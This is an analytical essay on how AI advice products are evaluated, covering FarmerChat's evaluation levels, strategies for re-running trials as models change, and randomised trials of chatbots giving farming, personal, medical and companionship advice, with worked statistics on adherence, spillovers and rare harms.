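FarmerChat gives small farmers advice on crops, livestock and pests by voice, text and image. Digital Green, a non-profit, built it because human farm advisers struggle to reach remote areas in time (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, *Farmer.Chat*, 2024). It now serves around 1.6 million farmers in six countries, who have each used it about ten times on average. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation* reviews its results at each level. Digital Green's chief executive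 co-wrote that paper with one other person, so it is partly a self-assessment.

At level 1, Digital Green tested the model on a set of questions about crops. Extra training raised its recall, the share of the correct responses it produced, from 0.26 to just over 0.5, but the model still missed nearly half of what it should have said. Recall also doesn't account for wrong advice, so a model that gives every correct step and adds a harmful one can still have perfect recall.

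Level 2 brought several quick gains. Dropping a long registration form raised the share of people who finished signing up by 21 per cent. When a phone company stopped charging for the data FarmerChat uses, queries rose by 31 per cent, though other things may have changed at the same time. Farmers who opened illustrated stories had longer sessions, which could mean they were either interested or confused.

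At level 3, about seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey said they had done something on their farm because of the advice. This is encouraging evidence that users follow the advice, but it comes from people who chose to use the app and reported on themselves. It also doesn't show whether the action helped, since the weaker shopkeepers in Kenya would probably have reported acting on advice too.

Trust is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Rural 21, a magazine on rural development, describes tests of FarmerChat in India and Kenya in which farmers trusted the advice more when it matched their own experience and what other advisers had told them. It is sensible for farmers to check a chatbot against experience, but advice can help most when it contradicts what they already do, and that may be when they are least willing to follow it.

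Level 4 is still under way. Digital Green is running randomised trials with the International Food Policy Research Institute and the University of Bordeaux. The product has reached 1.6 million farmers. There is good evidence that people use it and some evidence that they act on its advice, but its effect on harvests and incomes remains unknown.

### When to run the trial again

IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes a cycle for evaluating products that keep changing. A team waits until its product is reasonably stable, then runs a full impact trial. After that, it uses A/B tests to compare each new version with the current one, relying on surrogate outcomes where the real ones take too long to measure. When enough has changed, it runs another full trial that includes a comparison group without the product.

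IDinsight suggests adding the gains from A/B tests to the original result for a rough running total, but warns that this rests on strong assumptions. Suppose a trial finds that farmers with an adviser harvest 10 per cent more than farmers without it (the figures are invented). Over the next two years, A/B tests show that two new versions add 3 points and 2 points, for a total of 15. Meanwhile, farmers without the adviser start using a free chatbot that raises their harvests by 8 per cent. The adviser's users now harvest 115 units for every 108 harvested by the other farmers, an advantage of about 6.5 per cent. A/B tests can't detect this smaller advantage, because everyone in them has the adviser. The total will also tend to be too high if the team keeps whichever version looks best, since some versions will have looked best by chance.

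Surrogates need the same care. IDinsight suggests that the types of question people ask an AI business coach might predict how much it helps them. But in the published account of the Kenyan trial, owners who gained and owners who lost asked similar questions, so question type would not have predicted who benefited. How owners used the answers might have been a better predictor, but it is harder to record automatically.

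IDinsight gives three reasons to repeat the full trial. The people the product serves, or the help available without it, may have changed. The product may have changed, as when a mathematics tutor adds science. Or users may behave differently once the novelty has worn off. These reasons are sensible, but they leave the decision to a team that may not want to risk a bad result. It would be safer to list, before the first trial ends, the changes that would require another. For an advice product, that list should probably include a new underlying model, even if the interface stays the same, because a new model can change the advice people act on.

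The British government's manual on evaluation, the Magenta Book, also has an annex on AI interventions, and its 2026 edition adds an approach called "test and learn", which means starting small, measuring the results and adjusting the programme before expanding it. This suits a product whose model changes every few months, but short rounds of testing are better at detecting effects that appear quickly. A two-month round would be long enough to detect losses like those in Kenya but would miss any gain that took a year to appear.

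### Newer trials for farmers and firms

Several research teams have registered trials that follow participants for longer or measure outcomes closer to their incomes. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, in Kenya, and *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* both test FarmerChat. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* examines how maize farmers in Nigeria decide what to spend on fertiliser. Among trials with businesses, Anderson (2026) asks in *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* whether a customised model can stand in for a human mentor, and *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* covers unregistered firms. The table lists what the researchers plan to measure.

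| Place | Who takes part | Main outcomes | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakuru, Kenya | Farmers in 600 villages | Knowledge, farming practices, yields, household income | Two growing seasons |
| Oromia, Ethiopia | Farmers in 317 villages | Use of the app, knowledge, farming practices, productivity | June 2026 to December 2027 |
| Northern Nigeria | Maize farmers in 240 villages | Spending on fertiliser, trust in the advice, yields, gross margin | Two weeks of advice in June 2026, with the harvest as a later outcome |
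| Kampala, Uganda | Entrepreneurs | Business practices and performance | Several follow-up surveys |
| Indonesia | Informal firms | Sales, profits, employment, management | Not specified |

As with deworming, the benefits can spread to neighbours, so the three farm trials randomise whole villages. This reduces statistical power, because farmers in one village have the same weather and soil. Researchers may therefore need large samples. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an older digital advice service with 13,675 rice farmers in India.

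Another Kenyan study tries to separate the effect of AI advice from that of other help. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes a pilot, running until January 2027, with local farm entrepreneurs called agripreneurs. One group of agripreneurs and their farmers gets AI advice and a digital tool for coordinating with each other, while the control group carries on as usual. The full trial will add a group that gets only the advice. If the package works and advice alone doesn't, a government would know not to pay for a chatbot by itself.

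The Ethiopian trial should provide better evidence on lasting effects than the two months in Kenya could, but it will face the versioning problem because FarmerChat's makers are unlikely to leave the model unchanged for 18 months, and farmers would be worse off if they did. If the researchers record which version answered each question, they can at least describe what the farmers received. They could learn more by giving a randomly chosen group of villages each major update one season late. Comparing those villages with the rest would show how the update affected harvests, which no test of the model's answers can measure.

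## Personal and medical advice from AI: what three trials measured

A farmer who takes a chatbot's advice can weigh the harvest, but when someone asks a chatbot whether to confront a sister or take an antibiotic, it is often unclear what a good result would be or how to measure it. Three recent trials dealt with this problem in different ways. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked people about their well-being a few weeks after one conversation. In another trial, economists used a Chinese hospital's records to see which drugs and tests doctors ordered. The third followed people in Britain who talked to a chatbot every weekday for a month.

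### One conversation with GPT-4o

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a type of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model widely used at the time.

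In eight of the nine groups, participants discussed a personal problem with the model. The researchers varied the model's instructions in three ways: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for specific steps or general advice, and whether they included the participant's personal details and answers. Each of the eight groups got a different combination. The ninth group, the control, talked to the same model about a hobby or interest.

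Two to three weeks later, 2,190 people (95 per cent) completed the follow-up. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 76 per cent said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 60 per cent of the controls. Right after the conversation, this group had felt slightly worse than the controls, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes on something that troubled them, but the gap had closed by the follow-up. On a combined score from ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, sleep and anxiety, the difference was then −0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.04. A unit on such a score is usually close to one standard deviation, so any lasting difference between the two kinds of conversation was probably very small.

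Giving the model personal details raised reported adherence from 74 to 78 per cent and well-being at the follow-up by 0.05, compared with advice given without those details. People who got personalised advice still did no better than people who had talked about a hobby.

### What "followed the advice" means

The 76 per cent figure is limited evidence of what people did, because they may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Even in the control group, 60 per cent reported following advice that GPT-4o gave in a chat about hobbies, though it is easy to try a board game that a chatbot recommends. We can't subtract 60 from 76 to find out how many people changed their behaviour, because the two groups were reporting on different advice.

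Adherence is also different from influence. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people with back pain to walk more, and 70 of them do. If 55 of those 70 would have done so anyway, because they had already decided to do something about their backs, the advice changed what 15 people did. A trial could estimate that number by asking a control group with the same problem whether they had started walking more. The control group in Luettgau and colleagues' trial had also picked one of the three subjects before random assignment, so a future trial with a similar design could ask everyone what they had done about the subject they picked.

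People who followed the advice felt better at the follow-up than people who didn't, but the difference was at least as large among the controls. Following almost any suggestion may be good for people, but selection bias is an equally good explanation, because people who are ready to make a change are more likely to act on advice and more likely to feel better soon.

The researchers are concerned that reported adherence stayed above 60 per cent even when the stakes were high. This would matter a lot if it held for decisions such as leaving a job. But GPT-4o itself graded the stakes, and most participants asked about fairly minor matters, so the trial is weak evidence about how people treat advice on life-changing decisions.

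### Hobby chats and waiting lists

Luettgau and colleagues had the control group talk about hobbies with a friendly chatbot, so their comparison measures the added effect of discussing a personal problem. It can't show whether advice from AI is better than no advice or advice from a friend. If 20 minutes with any chatbot improved well-being for weeks, both groups would gain and the difference between them would still be zero. Such a lasting effect seems unlikely here because well-being in both groups was back near its starting level by the follow-up, but this before-and-after comparison has the usual weaknesses.

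Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, instead gave 486 American students either an AI well-being app called Flourish or a place on a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list, by about a third of a standard deviation, and their loneliness had fallen faster. The researchers found no effect on depression, anxiety or stress. This comparison shows what the app added to students' ordinary lives, but it can't separate the effect of the app's content from the effect of knowing that one is getting help. The two trials' results are compatible, because a tool can be better than a waiting list without being better than a pleasant conversation about something like gardening. Three of the six researchers work for the company behind the app or hold shares in it.

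Two to three weeks is enough time to have a difficult talk with a partner, but not to find out whether a new career was a good idea. General well-being is also an imprecise measure of whether advice helped with a specific problem. Someone who follows good advice about asking for a raise may earn $3,000 more a year and report the same mood as before. Researchers could follow up later and ask people about the problem they had brought, such as whether the pain had gone or whether they had found a job.

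### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

Hospital records avoid some of the problems with self-reports because doctors have to enter what they order. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long trial in June 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, where an outpatient visit lasts about nine minutes. When a patient booked online, usually about a day ahead, a random draw decided whether they received a link to a medical chatbot that asked about their symptoms and gave them personal guidance. The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits.

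When the chatbot mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5 per cent of the time, compared with 7.8 per cent for antibiotics and 3.8 per cent for traditional Chinese medicine. It also usually raised these subjects itself. For example, patients mentioned tests in 8.5 per cent of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58 per cent of its replies.

Doctors' decisions changed in the same direction. Across all visits compared, 87 per cent ended with a prescription and 23 per cent included a test. Patients with access to the chatbot used it before only 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17.1 per cent. Dividing the effect of offering the chatbot by 0.171 gives the effect of using it.

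| Outcome of the visit | Effect of the offer (points) | Effect of use (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine prescribed | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics prescribed | −1.5 | −9 |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

The division assumes that the offer had no effect on patients who didn't open the link. But the hospital also sent a separate message encouraging patients to use the chatbot, which might have prompted some non-users to think harder about what they needed. If the message lowered prescriptions among non-users by 1 point, the effect of use would be (4.6 − 0.829 × 1) / 0.171, or about 22 points instead of 27. Low take-up also magnifies chance errors. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points for the effect of the offer in the first row,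 which becomes about 7 points for the effect of use.

Even 20 points is a very large effect for a short chat before a nine-minute appointment, but two findings make it more believable. The changes occurred mostly among doctors who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, and were largely absent among those who thought patients should strictly follow instructions. Also, 81 per cent of the users who answered a survey said they had told the doctor about the chatbot.

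The users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, so the effect might be different for the older patients who ignored the link. Every user got the same chatbot, so the trial also can't show how much of the effect came from its cautious advice about drugs and how much from patients arriving better prepared. Randomly giving some patients a version with less cautious advice about drugs would separate the two.

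Chen and colleagues attribute the caution to developers' fear of being sued. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time did list protecting the company from legal harm among their aims, but warning people against treating themselves with antibiotics is also good medical practice. The conversation logs are strong evidence that the advice leaned toward caution, but much weaker evidence of why.

They also sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All six recommended tests without caution at least 92 per cent of the time, but medication only 10 to 56 per cent of the time. This is an easy way to check whether a trial's result might still hold with a different model, which was a problem for the Kenyan business adviser. However, it can show only that a newer model gives similar advice, and patients and doctors might respond to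 that model differently.

### Randomising doctors as well as patients

Doctors who often see patients who have a chatbot's warnings in mind might start prescribing less to everyone, including the control patients. As with deworming, this spillover would make the measured effect too small.

To check for this, Chen and colleagues randomised in two layers. They first drew 117 of the 179 doctors into an "exposed" group. Half of the online bookings with those doctors, again chosen at random, came with a link to the chatbot. No patient of the other 62 doctors received one. An invented example shows what each comparison adds:

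| Patients | Visits ending in a prescription |
|---|---|
| Exposed doctor, link to the chatbot | 82% |
| Exposed doctor, no link | 87% |
| Unexposed doctor, no link | 90% |

The first two rows differ by 5 points, which is the direct effect among patients of the same doctors. The last two differ by a further 3 points, which spread through the doctors' habits, so the full effect on patients with a link is 8 points.

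In the actual trial, the last two groups had nearly the same outcomes, and any difference between exposed and unexposed doctors disappeared as soon as the trial ended. This is good evidence against spillovers at this level of use. But only about one in twelve of the exposed doctors' online appointments was with a patient who had used the chatbot beforehand. If most patients arrived with AI advice, doctors would have much more reason to change their habits.

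The researchers looked at the same patients again between October and December 2025, three to six months after the trial, when the link had expired. Both groups had returned to the hospital at similar rates, and the difference in prescriptions had disappeared. Patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test at a later visit, though this estimate was only marginally significant. If all of that difference came from the roughly 17 per cent who had used the chatbot, their chance of a test was about 9 percentage points higher, months after one short conversation. Some may have kept consulting other AI tools, which could help explain the effect, but its size is also a reason to suspect chance.

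### Whether the patients were better off

Chen and colleagues decline to say whether the chatbot helped patients overall. Chinese doctors are known to prescribe too many antibiotics, so a fall in prescriptions could be an improvement, but the records don't show which patients needed the drugs they weren't prescribed. Likewise, an extra test may catch a disease early or waste a patient's money. Spending on drugs fell by about 7 yuan per visit and spending on tests rose by about 6, though the rise could easily be due to chance. Total spending did not clearly change.

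The fall in return visits was only marginally significant. Patients who didn't return may have recovered, gone to another hospital or decided that a second trip wasn't worth it.

Patients' opinions are also inconclusive. Only 13 per cent of patients answered the survey, and the response rate was lower in the chatbot group. Patients offered the chatbot were less likely to say they would fully comply with the doctor's advice (84.5 per cent, compared with 90 per cent of the controls) and slightly less likely to be very satisfied with the visit. But they bought the prescribed drugs and completed the tests at about the same rate as the controls. Exposed doctors were somewhat more likely to report that patients described their symptoms very clearly.

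Better data would narrow the disagreement. Independent doctors could review a random sample of records, without knowing who had the chatbot, and judge whether each drug and test was necessary. Researchers could also phone patients a month later to ask whether they had recovered. Even then, someone would have to weigh different kinds of benefit and harm. For every 1,000 visits with access to the chatbot, about 46 fewer ended in a prescription and 27 more included a test. Suppose reviewers found that 36 of those 46 prescriptions would have been useless and 10 would have helped, and that 5 of the 27 tests found something treatable. Whether the chatbot did more good than harm would then depend on how ill the 10 patients were, how much the 5 findings helped, and how much weight to give people outside the trial, who benefit when prescribing fewer antibiotics slows the growth of drug resistance.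 A hospital, an insurer and a patient could reasonably disagree because they might weigh these effects differently.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

How much people enjoy a chatbot that acts like a friend at first can be a poor guide to whether it helps them. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They used a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity, to create five versions of the same model. The warmest joked, confided in users and showed an interest in the relationship, while the coldest was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version and to conversations about either personal and emotional matters or British politics.

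The warmer versions left people in a better mood after a conversation than the colder ones did, by about 2.5 points out of 100. After a month, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05) or to loneliness and social ties (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

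The warm chatbots also lost much of their appeal. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first session, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. Still, people who used the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. A company that trained its models on ratings from first conversations would therefore overestimate how much users will like a warm personality later, and would learn nothing about users' health from those ratings.

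Kirk and colleagues conclude in their abstract that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit to psychological and social health, but this is broader than their evidence supports. Everyone in the randomised comparison had a chatbot, so that comparison shows only that a warm chatbot was no better than a cold one. To study the effect of a month's use, they compared these people with 1,506 others who had just one conversation, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. In that weaker comparison, a month of talking about politics was associated with slightly better emotional health, while a month of emotional conversations was associated with no difference.

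### Personalisation over five days

Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice from a model that had some information about them. A later study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), suggests this may depend on how and when researchers ask. In that study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot could draw on earlier conversations, another's had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third's started afresh each day.

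Personalisation mostly made no difference, including to how close people felt to the chatbot and how much they regretted sharing. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people who used the ordinary version, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The questionnaire group then partly caught up. The researchers suggest that a chatbot feels intrusive if it seems to know you too soon. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on. It differed from the ordinary chatbot only in its instructions on how to personalise, so the wording of those instructions may have put people off.

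Akbulut and colleagues also asked about advice immediately after each conversation, whereas Luettgau and colleagues asked people weeks later what they had done. A person might be annoyed by a personal suggestion at first and still act on it the following week.

Over the five days, all three groups came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure matters more than personalisation. This is plausible, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and the analysis excluded dropouts, who may have liked the chatbot less. Participants were randomly assigned to the three groups, but the trend over time is another before-and-after comparison.

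### Asking experts to predict the benefit

Asking experienced people which advice will work best is quicker than running trials like these. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, recruited 161 people who worked in jobs such as teaching, counselling, fitness coaching and human resources to read posts from a Reddit forum on self-discipline and compare replies without knowing their source. Two replies to each post came from GPT-4o and GPT-5, and two were popular comments by forum members.

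The raters preferred both AI models' replies to even the top-rated human comment, and the gap widened when they ranked the replies by likely long-term benefit. For that ranking, the researchers told them to consider motivation, but also to imagine the person following the advice consistently for several months. That assumption excludes much of what goes wrong with advice. Owners in the Ghanaian consulting trial, for instance, gave up sensible practices before the study ended.

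GPT-4o did well in these ratings, and it is also the model whose advice produced no lasting gain in well-being over a hobby chat. These results are compatible, because its advice may be better than a stranger's comment on Reddit while neither does much for the person who asked. The AI replies were also longer, at about 190 words compared with 113 for the top human comments in a subset of the posts, and raters may take thoroughness as a sign that advice will work. Kumar and colleagues say they measured perceived quality, not outcomes.

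Trained professionals can struggle to agree on whether AI advice is harmful. To build a filter for their trial, Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors grade AI replies from safe to severely harmful. Agreement between graders ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers had to discard some graders' scores and many disputed replies before training the filter.

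Expert review is still useful for catching a wrong dose or a dangerous omission, which would be unethical to test on patients. Researchers could test how well experts predict long-term benefit by having them rate several versions of an AI adviser before a trial, then checking whether people given the higher-rated versions did better.

### Harms too rare for a trial to find

No one in Luettgau and colleagues' trial reported seeing harmful or distressing content. Between 6 and 8 per cent of people in each group became noticeably more depressed or anxious by the follow-up, but the rates were similar whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby. This is reassuring about common harms, but a trial of this size could easily miss rare ones.

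Suppose that none of the 2,302 participants suffered some particular serious harm, such as a medical emergency caused by the advice. If each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases at all is:

(1 − p)^2302

The chance of seeing no cases among 2,302 people falls to 5 per cent when the risk p is about 0.0013, or 1.3 per thousand. At any lower risk, that chance is above 5 per cent, so by the usual standard the trial can't rule the risk out. Statisticians approximate this upper limit with a shortcut called the rule of three. After no cases among n people, the upper limit on the risk is about 3/n, which here is 3/2,302.

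A risk this small matters if enough people take it. OpenAI found that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). The table applies several possible risks to that number.

| True risk of the harm | Chance of no cases among 2,302 people | Cases among 230 million people |
|---|---|---|
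| 1.3 per 1,000 | 5% | 300,000 |
| 1 per 10,000 | 79% | 23,000 |
| 1 per 100,000 | 98% | 2,300 |
| 1 per million | 99.8% | 230 |

The 300,000 figure illustrates scale and is not an estimate of harm. The true risk could be zero. It could also be higher than 1.3 per thousand among ChatGPT's users, because some are seriously ill or in crisis, and many return week after week. The trial's participants had one conversation each, and the filter blocked potentially harmful replies that 22 of them would otherwise have seen. The number of users has also grown, to over 300 million a week by July 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

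Bringing the upper limit down to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 participants without a single case. This method works only for harms that never happen without the advice. Heart attacks and suicide attempts happen anyway, so researchers have to compare groups. If an emergency normally happens to 1 person in 1,000 during a trial and bad advice doubles that risk, the trial needs about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. If the normal risk is 1 in 100,000, it needs more than 2 million in each.

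Matching chat logs to hospital records could cover that many people without a trial, but people who ask a chatbot about chest pain are already more likely to have a heart attack than people who don't. An A/B test of each new model would avoid this selection bias, but it would compare two models rather than advice with no advice. The company would still need users' permission to find out what happened to them.
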